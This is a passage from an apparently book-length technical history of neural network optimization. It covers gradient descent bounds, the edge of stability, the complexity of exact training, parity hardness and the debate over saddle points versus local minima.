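Cheap steps would be little use if the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of parameters, as the number of grid points does. The previous section's bound has no explicit dependence on the dimension: gradient descent reaches a gradient no longer than ε within about 2LΔ/ε² steps, where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The bound rests on the fact that a step with learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L), which has a short proof. Suppose the loss f is L-smooth,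 which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

Moving from x to x + v changes the loss by the slope along the way, added up over the whole move. At a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by at most sL‖v‖. Adding up these differences from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

f(x + v) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + (L/2)‖v‖²

A gradient descent step is v = −η∇f(x), so

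f(new) ≤ f(old) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(old)‖²

With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). The steps together cannot lower it by more than Δ, so the bound follows.

The bound guarantees that gradient descent reaches a small gradient, but the loss there can still be high. In the XOR runs that never moved from Bland's large starting weights, the gradient was nearly zero at the outset, so they met the guarantee without solving the problem. The loss at a point with a small gradient depends on the landscape. So does whether gradient descent stays at the saddle points it approaches, which researchers began to study in earnest in 2015.

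### Noisy gradients

The same inequality shows what happens when the gradient is only an estimate. Suppose a step uses a random vector g whose average is the true gradient. The expected loss after the step is then at most

f(old) − η‖∇f‖² + (Lη²/2) × (average of ‖g‖²)

The useful part of the step grows in proportion to the learning rate η and the harmful part in proportion to η², so a large, noisy gradient g requires a smaller learning rate.

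One such estimate, which uses no backpropagation, is the slope of the loss along a random direction u, multiplied by u. Each component of u is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the slope is measured by evaluating the loss at two points, regardless of the number of parameters d. The average of the estimate is the true gradient. But the average of its squared length is (d + 2)‖∇f‖², so for the digit classifier it is typically more than a hundred times as long as the gradient and nearly perpendicular to it. The best learning rate is then 1/((d + 2)L), and the guaranteed gain per step is d + 2 times smaller than gradient descent's.

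Matching one gradient descent step on the digit classifier thus takes 23,862 random directions, or about 47,700 evaluations, twice as many as finite differences need. Averaging many directions before each step doesn't reduce this number, because it takes about d of them to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. The number is smaller if the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, which may help explain why evolution strategies, a family of methods built on such estimates, can work on large models.

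A minibatch gives a far better tradeoff between computation and noise. The loss is an average over the training examples, and so is its gradient. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues described changing the weights after every example, and also the method they used, which was to add up the gradients over all the examples first. Modern training usually does something in between. It draws B examples at random, averages their gradients to get g, and takes a step. If σ² is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the full gradient ∇f, then the average of ‖g‖² is ‖∇f‖² + σ²/B, with no factor of d.

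With 60,000 images and minibatches of 100, each step takes one six-hundredth of the computation of a full-gradient step. At a learning rate of 1/L, the expected loss falls by at least (‖∇f‖² − σ²/B)/(2L). If σ²/B is half of ‖∇f‖², this guaranteed fall is half that of a full-gradient step, so minibatches give 300 times as much guaranteed progress per multiplication.

The advantage shrinks as training goes on. Once ‖∇f‖² falls below σ²/B, the formula no longer guarantees any progress at this learning rate. A smaller rate or a larger batch restores the guarantee, but multiplying the batch by 100 reduces the typical size of the noise only tenfold.

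### Training at the edge of stability

All of these bounds assume that the learning rate η suits the curvature of the loss. The proof guarantees that the loss falls at every step only if L is below 2/η. The largest curvature at a given point is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which researchers call the sharpness.

The function ½Sx², whose sharpness is S everywhere, shows why 2/η matters. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is 20 and η is 0.09, the multiplier is −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. If η is 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and x gets farther away with each jump.

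In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during training and found that training can work even when the sharpness does not stay below 2/η. They used the full training set for every step to avoid noise from minibatches. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but never reached 2/η, which was 600. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening.

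At a learning rate of 0.01, where the threshold is 200, the sharpness rose to 200 and the network began to jump back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature. The jumps grew, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. In the bowl, the jumps would have kept growing forever, but the network recovered. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

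They also trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness reached the threshold of 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down. With momentum, a common modification that carries part of each step into the next, the sharpness levelled off at a different threshold, the one theory predicts for that method. The pattern also held in convolutional networks, a small language model, and standard image classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

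A learning rate small enough to satisfy the proof would have made training very slow. In a VGG network, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were tiny. Staying below the threshold would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished in 329 steps. The bound of 2LΔ/ε² is still true, but it applies to a version of gradient descent that would need about fifty times as many steps. Resetting the learning rate to 1/sharpness at each step, so that the loss always fell, also did much worse than a fixed rate chosen at the start.

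In shallow or very wide networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise only a little, and small learning rates are then quite practical. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness often drops near the end of training. With minibatches, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, where η is the learning rate, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower.

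### Why the jumps do not grow for ever

The bowl has the same curvature everywhere, but in a neural network the curvature changes from place to place. A two-parameter example, simplified from one in Berthier (2026), *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, is enough to show why this matters:

f(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y

The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley, and the sharpness on the floor is y. The slope in y is ½x² − 0.01, which is negative near the floor, so gradient descent raises y and moves into a steeper part of the valley. With a learning rate of 0.3, once y exceeds 6.67, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When x² exceeds 0.02, the slope in y becomes positive, so the jumps in x bring the sharpness down. Once y drops below 6.67, the jumps shrink again.

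Damian and colleagues had found in 2023 that the same thing happens for general losses. Suppose the setting is displaced by a distance x along the direction of greatest curvature, u, from a central point with sharpness S. The gradient there is approximately

∇f + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇f and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness at the central point. The middle term changes sign with each jump and cancels out. The last term contains x², so it never changes sign, and every step moves the network towards lower sharpness. Proofs that use only the slope and the curvature leave this term out.

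Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, used it to predict the path of training with the jumps averaged out. Their equation, the central flow, is

dw/dt = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S)

where w is the averaged setting and σ² is now the average of x². To find σ², they required that the sharpness stay exactly at 2/η whenever it would otherwise rise. In the two-parameter example this gives σ² = 0.02, the value at which the two pushes on y balance. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary descent along the gradient.

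They tested the equation on several kinds of network. In a transformer image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its threshold of 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached it around step 3,600. A general form of the central flow, which handles several eigenvalues, stayed close to the real path throughout, while ordinary descent without the sharpness term drifted away. The equation also predicted the size of the jumps.

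Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the central flow. The loss measured during training is higher, because the network is on the walls of the valley while the central flow, which is an averaged path, runs near the floor. The ups and downs of the measured loss can therefore hide steady progress. This progress is slower than plain gradient descent would be from the same place, since part of the gradient goes into holding the sharpness down. A larger learning rate moves the network faster, but through a smaller region of the landscape.

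The derivation is informal and covers only training on the full data set. Its predictions get worse at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and this happens more often with cross-entropy. Berthier gives the equation a firmer basis by assuming that the loss consists of a steep valley and a gentle slope along its floor. As the slope becomes gentler, the path of gradient descent approaches the central flow. He calls his results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because his method does not bound the error. He must also assume that the path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and he notes that one can build artificial examples where it does not.

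Other work from 2026 describes the jumps themselves. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold from a function of two consecutive settings w and w′, namely the sum of their losses minus ‖w − w′‖²/(2η). The gradient of this function is zero exactly where gradient descent stands still or alternates between two settings forever. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a smooth model that reproduces the spikes in the loss, which the central flow averages out. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow and their own more detailed model from the same two-setting function. They also extend both models to momentum and Adam, and in their experiments the models follow the real path from the start of training into the edge of stability.

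Ordinary training uses minibatches, where the evidence is less consistent. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports experiments that lowered the learning rate, reduced the momentum or enlarged the batch partway through training. In most cases the loss dropped at once and a measure of sharpness suited to minibatches rose to a higher plateau, much as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had seen with full batches. The exception was at intermediate batch sizes, where training had already almost finished and the sharpness did not change.

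Large language models usually train with a learning rate that falls over time, which raises the threshold. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) looked for the expected rise in sharpness in five language models, using copies saved at different stages of training. Calculating the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes too much computation at that size, so the researchers measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added random noise to its parameters. This measure rose during training. They checked it against the true sharpness only in a model of 14 million parameters, so the result for the larger ones is indirect.

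None of these models explains why the sharpness rises. The central flow assumes that it rises and describes how gradient descent responds. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers have proved that sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, whose units only add and multiply, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

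## Proofs that exact training is hard (from 1988)

Complexity theorists have shown that no exact training algorithm is likely to be fast in the worst case, even one that works directly on the training examples and the structure of the network. Nesterov's lower bound does not cover such algorithms, which exist for some small networks and could in principle replace both exhaustive search and gradient descent.

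Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps grows with the input size n. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a polynomial, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. As of early December 2026, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

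### Three units are enough

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied the XOR network extended to more inputs. It has two hidden units and one output unit, all with hard thresholds, and every input is 0 or 1. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gets every example in a labelled set right. A journal version followed in 1992.

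Blum and Rivest's proof translates Set-Splitting, which Lovász had already proved NP-complete, into this problem. In Set-Splitting, one must divide a set of items into two sides so that no group on a given list falls entirely on one side. Blum and Rivest give the network one input per item. The all-zero vector is labeled +. For each item, the vector with a single 1 in that item's position is labeled −. For each group, the vector with 1s in its members' positions is labeled +.

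Their example has three items and the groups {1,2} and {2,3}. Putting items 1 and 3 on one side and item 2 on the other splits both groups. This split gives the weights of the hidden units. Each unit handles one side, with weight −1 for the items on its side and 3, the number of items, for the rest, and switches on when its weighted sum is above −½.

| Input | Label | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | Both units on? |
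|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | + | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1,1,0) | + | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (0,1,1) | + | 2 | 2 | yes |
| (1,0,0) | − | −1 | 3 | no |
| (0,1,0) | − | 3 | −1 | no |
| (0,0,1) | − | −1 | 3 | no |

An output unit that computes "both on" now gets every example right. Conversely, suppose some weights classify every example correctly with such an output unit. We can then put each item on the side of a hidden unit that is off for it. If a whole group were on one unit's side, each member's weight would be low enough to switch the unit off. Their sum would be lower still, so the unit would also be off for the group's input. But that input is labeled +, so no group lies entirely on one side. Six further examples on three extra inputs force the output unit to compute "both on" rather than some other function.

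A polynomial-time training algorithm would therefore solve every Set-Splitting puzzle, and hence every problem in NP, in polynomial time. For a single threshold unit, linear programming solves the same training problem in polynomial time.

Nimrod Megiddo had already shown in 1986 that separating points with two planes is NP-complete when the points can lie anywhere. In 1987, Stephen Judd showed that training is NP-complete for irregular networks whose size grows with the number of inputs, even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right.

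Blum and Rivest also found that the difficulty can depend on the choice of network. Training the three-unit network is still NP-complete when the output unit computes XOR, provided that the inputs may take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify the same data if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, because multiplying two linear functions gives a quadratic one. Training that unit takes polynomial time.

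### An exact algorithm for one hidden layer

Hard thresholds are rare in modern networks. For ReLU units, Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee gave an exact algorithm in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016, published at a conference in 2018). The algorithm trains a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of w units and a single output on n examples, and finds the global minimum of any convex loss, such as squared error.

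A ReLU unit is either on for an example, passing its weighted sum through unchanged, or off, giving 0. If one knew which examples switch each unit on, the network's output on every example would be an ordinary linear function of the hidden weights and biases. The output weights do not spoil this, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. The size of an output weight can therefore move into the hidden unit, which leaves only its sign:

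f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ ReLU(aᵢ·x + bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to 1 or −1

The algorithm goes through every combination of signs and on/off patterns. For each one, it minimises the loss over the hidden weights and biases that produce that pattern. This is a convex problem with (d + 1)w unknowns and nw linear constraints, so it has no bad local minima and standard software can solve it. The solution with the lowest loss across all combinations is the global minimum.

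The number of cases is finite because each unit's on/off boundary is a hyperplane, the generalisation of a straight line to d dimensions. A hyperplane can split n points in at most about n^d ways, far fewer than the 2ⁿ ways of dividing them arbitrarily. With w units and two signs for each, the number of cases is at most

2^w × n^(dw)

For XOR with two hidden units, the four inputs allow 14 splits, which are the same 14 Boolean functions that Bland used as starting points. This gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 convex problems, few enough to solve on a laptop. With 100 examples and the same two inputs and two hidden units, the bound on the number of problems is 2² × 100⁴, or 400 million. Solving that many at a thousand per second would take about four and a half days.

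The digit classifier has ten outputs, so the algorithm does not apply to it. A version with one output, 784 inputs, 30 hidden units and 60,000 examples would need up to 2³⁰ × 60,000^23,520 cases, or roughly 10^112,000. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz, Serra and Tsay, 2023), a survey, cites a tighter bound on the number of splits, which lowers the total to about 10^54,700. Trying every setting of the same network at 8 bits per parameter would take about 10^57,000 evaluations. Unlike that search, the algorithm finds the exact minimum, but it is no more feasible because its exponent, dw, is almost the number of parameters.

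For a fixed network, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of examples. Arora and colleagues noted that the exponential dependence on the number of inputs is unavoidable unless P = NP. They left open whether training might be easier for networks with few inputs. Froese and Hertrich showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that exact training stays NP-hard with just two inputs and one output.

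Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as training data in the plane. To fit the data, the network must build ridges, and each ridge can run at only a few slopes. Each slope stands for a possible choice in one part of the puzzle, and data points where ridges may cross link the choices. Training is hard here because the network has many hidden units. With many inputs, even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard to train exactly, as Huchette and colleagues report.

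*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units is also NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with one input and one output.

### Why a second output makes training harder

With one output, exact training is in NP. A proof that some loss is achievable only needs to list which examples switch on which hidden units and the sign of each output weight. Anyone can check the proof by solving one convex problem.

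This no longer works with two outputs, because each hidden unit then has two output weights. Moving the size of one into the unit's input weights leaves the other free to take any value, and that value multiplies the unknown input weights. Even when all the on/off patterns are known, the remaining equations contain products of unknowns, and the system need not be convex.

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that can be translated into this one in polynomial time. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) explain in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* that ∃ℝ contains all of NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NP and ∃ℝ could still be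 equal, but most researchers think this unlikely.

Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ. Their networks have one hidden layer, three outputs, and a pattern of missing connections chosen to make training difficult. The units output their weighted sums unchanged, so a fully connected network of the same kind would be easy to train.

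Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) removed this objection in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*. Their result covers the problem of deciding whether an ordinary fully connected ReLU network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer can fit the data perfectly. To prove it, they encoded two kinds of constraint, X + Y = Z and X·Y = 1, as training examples. Together, these constraints can encode any problem in ∃ℝ.

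Bertschinger and colleagues represent each variable by the slope of one piece of the network's output, which the surrounding data points leave free. A data point where several such pieces overlap forces their contributions to add up to a fixed number, which encodes the sums. Encoding the products requires the second output. If an output must climb from a flat stretch to a fixed height at a fixed data point, the distance from the bend to the data point is the height divided by the slope. Both outputs use the same hidden units, so they bend in the same places. The slope in one output therefore fixes the position of the bend, which fixes the slope in the other through a nonlinear relation. They chose the data so that this relation is X·Y = 1.

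Bertschinger and colleagues also proved that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights. An exhaustive search through every 32-bit setting would therefore miss the exact optimum for such data, although it could come very close.

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why backpropagation beats the general-purpose solvers that handle many large NP-complete problems well. Those solvers narrow down a finite list of possibilities, and problems in ∃ℝ may have no such list. This can only be part of the explanation, because networks with one output do have a finite list and people train those with gradient descent too.

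The difficulty of exact training also depends on the kind of unit. With hard thresholds, exact training remains in NP for any number of outputs, and Huchette and colleagues describe an exact algorithm for threshold networks of any depth. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that with sigmoid units, it is not clear whether any algorithm can always decide if a given loss is achievable.

### What the proofs leave open

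These theorems concern the worst possible data and mostly the exact minimum. Blum and Rivest's examples encode a puzzle, and nothing suggests that photographs or sentences do. Practical training also doesn't need the exact minimum. Abrahamsen and colleagues and Bertschinger and colleagues both leave open whether their problems remain as hard if the network may miss the optimum by a small amount.

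Training can still be hard when an approximate answer is acceptable. Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a single ReLU unit, it is NP-hard even to get within a certain factor of the lowest error, where the factor grows slowly with the size of the data. This requirement is strict when the lowest error is close to zero, because even a small error can then be many times larger than the lowest.

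Matena and Raffel (2022), in *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks*, found that the earlier reductions relied on exact alignments between examples, which an arbitrarily small change to the data could destroy. They then repaired the proof to show that training a single ReLU unit is NP-hard even for data in general position, which has no such alignments. Noise in the measurements therefore does not by itself make exact training easy.

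Extra hidden units do help, because a network with at least as many hidden units as examples can always fit the data perfectly, provided no two identical inputs have different labels. Matena and Raffel use far fewer, 2⌈n/(d + 1)⌉, which is about twice the minimum that can fit arbitrary labels. They sort the examples along one input, cut the list into blocks of d + 1, and give each block two hidden units that are off for all earlier blocks. Fitting a block therefore doesn't change the network's outputs on earlier blocks, so the construction takes polynomial time.

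For 60,000 examples in general position with 784 inputs, that is 154 hidden units for one output. The enumeration is hopeless with only 30 units, but finding a perfect fit with 154 is a routine calculation. Matena and Raffel warn that the resulting network is usually very ill-conditioned, so small changes to its input can change its output a great deal. A perfect fit found this way may therefore be useless on new data. None of the hardness theorems directly covers performance on new data.

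### A task that defeats gradient descent itself

The limits implied by NP-hardness apply to every algorithm, including gradient descent, but only if P ≠ NP. Another kind of theorem doesn't need that assumption and concerns algorithms that learn from averages over the data, as gradient descent does. Its main example is parity, the family of functions that generalise XOR.

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model in 1993. In this model, an algorithm chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average over all the data, to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. Abbe and Sandon explain in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that gradients fit this description because a gradient is the average of the slopes on the individual examples, and noise or rounding accounts for the tolerance.

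Let the label be the parity of some unknown subset of d inputs, each of which is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 2^d possible subsets, and their parity functions are uncorrelated. For any query whose values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the answer "no correlation" is accurate enough. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates out of 2^d.

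With 100 inputs and a tolerance of one in a million, each query rules out at most 10^12 of about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates. Finding the right candidate can take about 10^18 queries, or 40,000 years at a million queries a second. In general, the algorithm needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

An algorithm that sees the individual examples can solve the same task quickly. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for inputs in the hidden subset and 0 for the rest. If the example (1,1,0) has label 1, then s₁ + s₂ is odd. If (0,1,1) also has label 1, then s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if (1,1,1) has label 0, then s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and last facts imply that s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. With d inputs, about d examples give enough equations, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves them in polynomial time.

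Noise removes this advantage because wrong labels make the equations contradict one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm for noisy parity takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses two gaps in Kearns's theorem. The theorem lets the error in each answer be as misleading as possible, whereas real gradient noise is random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, although in practice training fails even on the one parity that uses all the inputs.

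Shoshani and Shamir studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which need only k + 1 units to compute the parity of k inputs exactly. They added random noise to each gradient descent step and used a simple loss that rewards correlation with the label. For any fixed parity, the gradient at a typical random setting of the weights is exponentially small in k, so training amounts to a random walk.

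The constants in their theorem are loose, so it applies only to parities of hundreds of inputs, while real training fails with far fewer. The theorem also depends on standard networks and starting values. Abbe and Sandon showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity on a network designed so that training carries out Gaussian elimination, but nobody would build such a network for another purpose.

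### Why most real tasks escape

Parity is hard for gradient descent when many inputs matter jointly and no smaller group carries any information. When only k of the n inputs matter, the number of queries needed grows roughly like n^k instead of 2ⁿ. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent.

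The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient contains a weak signal for the relevant inputs from the beginning, which training gradually amplifies while the loss hardly moves. A random search could also produce a sudden drop, but it would succeed most often at the very start, and they saw no early successes in a million runs. The number of steps grew faster on larger problems than on small ones.

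Real inputs are also far from uniformly random, which can make the relevant inputs easier to find. Suppose the target is the parity of three inputs, written as +1 or −1, and every input is independently +1 three quarters of the time, so that its average is ½. The covariance of the parity with each relevant input is then (½)² × (1 − ¼) = 3/16, and with every irrelevant input it is zero, so the first gradient can distinguish each relevant input from the irrelevant ones. If the inputs were +1 half of the time, both covariances would be zero. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves that gradient descent learns sums of parities when the inputs have suitable structure.

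Language and images have plenty of such partial signals. An edge detector is useful before the network can recognise a face, and the most common next word is a better guess than a random one. This is a plausible reason why gradient descent works on them, but nobody has proved it, because nobody has a precise description of the distribution of real data. A cipher is designed so that a partly correct key works no better than a wrong one, so we should expect gradient descent to do badly on it.

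### Where other methods match or beat gradient descent

Arora's enumeration solves many separate convex problems, but Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that a single one is enough for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Their problem has two weight vectors for each possible on/off pattern of a single unit, one for a positive output weight and one for a negative. The penalty makes most of the vectors exactly zero, and those that remain are the hidden units of an optimal network. For XOR, one problem with 28 vectors replaces the 784 separate ones.

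This works only if the network has enough hidden units, though n + 1 always suffice. The method can take polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs without contradicting Froese and Hertrich because their networks have neither the penalty nor enough hidden units. With many inputs, the number of patterns is still huge. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) gives an example in which 300 data points with ten inputs each lead to about 30^10, or 6 × 10^14, variables.

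Kim and Pilanci keep only a random sample of the patterns. In that example, about 30 units' worth was enough to optimise the loss well. They prove that for normally distributed random data, with the number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, this method takes polynomial time and gets within a factor of order √(log n) of the true minimum. If, in addition, fewer than half of the on/off patterns change during training, they prove the same guarantee for gradient descent wherever it stops. Real data is not normally distributed noise, so the theorem is at best a partial explanation, but it shows that a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy to approximate in a typical case.

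Gradient descent loses its advantage when the weights must be whole numbers, because it cannot take small steps. Hard-threshold units make this worse because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Icarte and colleagues (2019) trained such networks, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, by integer programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

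The difficulty is that the network multiplies unknown weights W by unknown signals. If u is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off, the product z = W·u is equivalent to two constraints that a solver can handle:

|z| ≤ u and |z − W| ≤ 1 − u

When u is 0, the first forces z to be 0, and when u is 1, the second forces z to equal W. Solvers can then discard large groups of settings without trying them. According to Huchette and colleagues, the resulting networks are often good, especially on new data, but many of these methods do not scale well. The formulation needs a separate z for each combination of such a weight and a training example, so the digit classifier's 300 output weights and 60,000 images alone would require 18 million.

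Matena and Raffel's second algorithm comes closest to beating gradient descent at training networks. They represented the on/off patterns of a ReLU network as the corners of a zonotope, a many-sided solid in which each edge is parallel to a training example. Moving along an edge switches one hidden unit on or off for one example, unless examples are specially aligned. The search starts at a random corner and solves the convex problem for its pattern. It then does the same for all neighbouring corners and moves to the one with the lowest loss, stopping when no neighbour improves on the current corner. Like gradient descent, this is a local search, but each move goes to the best weights within a region of the loss landscape.

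The experiments used small problems. In one, a random network with two hidden units generated the labels from four inputs. Another involved telling coats from pullovers using 350 clothing images, each reduced to eight numbers. The search clearly beat gradient descent on the synthetic data. On the image tasks, a faster variant did better than gradient descent when the network had moderately fewer units than it needed to fit the data, and otherwise did about as well. Gradient descent therefore does stop at a higher loss than necessary when a network is barely large enough. The search is still not guaranteed to find a global minimum, and each move can take a lot of computation, since a network with 16 hidden units and 350 examples has up to 5,600 neighbouring patterns, each with its own convex problem to solve.

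## Are the obstacles local minima or saddle points? (from 2014)

The hardness proofs concern the worst possible data. Practitioners were more immediately worried that gradient descent on ordinary data would end in a bad local minimum. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, most people trained small networks, and training often did not converge reliably. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that neural networks got a reputation for being finicky, which helped push researchers towards kernel machines and boosting. Those methods have convex losses, so they have no bad local minima.

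The same fear led researchers who stayed with neural networks to develop remedies. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, give the example of unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data so that the main training starts from better weights. By 2014, however, stochastic gradient descent from random weights was reaching negligible training error on complex tasks without such remedies. People who trained larger networks had also noticed that repeated runs ended with different weights but performed about equally well.

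### The argument from random matrices

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are the main obstacle in a large network. Leaving aside zero eigenvalues, a critical point is a local minimum only if all n eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. If their signs were independent coin flips, the chance of this would be 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 512 for the nine parameters of the XOR network and about one in 10^7182 for the digit classifier.

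The signs of the eigenvalues are not independent, even in a random symmetric matrix. A 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places has eigenvalues s ± √(d² + b²), where s = (a + c)/2 and d = (a − c)/2. In the standard Gaussian model, s, d and b are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, so the point (s, d, b) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both eigenvalues are positive when s exceeds √(d² + b²), that is, when the point lies within 45 degrees of the positive s axis. That cone covers (1 − cos 45°)/2, or 14.6 per cent, of all directions, compared with the 25 per cent expected if the signs were independent.

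The gap widens quickly with size. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, calculated that for large n the chance falls like

exp(−(ln 3 / 4) n²) ≈ exp(−0.275 n²)

For n = 100, this probability is roughly 10^−1,200, compared with 10^−30 for coin flips. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are spaced apart in a nearly fixed pattern around zero, so they are very unlikely to all have the same sign. *How many eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix are positive?* (Majumdar, Nadal and colleagues, 2010) found that the variance of the number of positive eigenvalues grows only like (ln n)/π². With 1,000 eigenvalues, that number is typically within about one of 500, while the number of heads in 1,000 coin flips typically differs from 500 by about 16.

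These figures are for a matrix drawn in isolation, and the Hessian at a critical point of a surface behaves differently. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) studies random surfaces whose heights are normally distributed, with similar heights at nearby points. At a critical point of such a surface, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are spread out in the shape of a semicircle. Low points tend to lie in hollows, where the surface curves upwards in every direction, so the whole semicircle shifts towards positive values as the height decreases. This shift is much less improbable than the eigenvalues of an isolated matrix all being positive, which has a probability of about exp(−0.275 n²). Critical points of all kinds therefore outnumber minima by a factor of only about eⁿ, or 10^43 for n = 100.

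Their result also links height to the share of negative eigenvalues, which researchers call the index. Let x be the depth of a critical point below the average height of the surface, as a fraction of a certain threshold depth. The typical index is then

α = ½ − (x√(1 − x²) + arcsin x)/π

| Depth x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of negative eigenvalues | 50% | 20% | 7% | 2% | 0% |

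When a local search reaches a critical point at the average height of the surface, the surface therefore curves downward in half of all directions. Below the threshold, critical points are typically minima.

Dauphin and colleagues concluded that almost every local minimum should be nearly as good as the global one. This goes further than the calculation by Bray and Dean, who found that most minima lie at one height regardless of the size of the region, while the deepest minimum gets deeper as the region grows and contains more minima.

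A larger doubt is whether a training loss resembles a random surface. A network's second derivatives all depend on the same weights and data, so they are far from independent. Its Hessian can also have many eigenvalues of exactly zero, while a random matrix almost never has any. At the XOR network's all-zero setting, for example, eight of the nine eigenvalues are zero. The random-matrix argument makes it plausible that minima with high loss are rare in large networks, but measurements are needed to find out whether they are.

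### Searching for critical points

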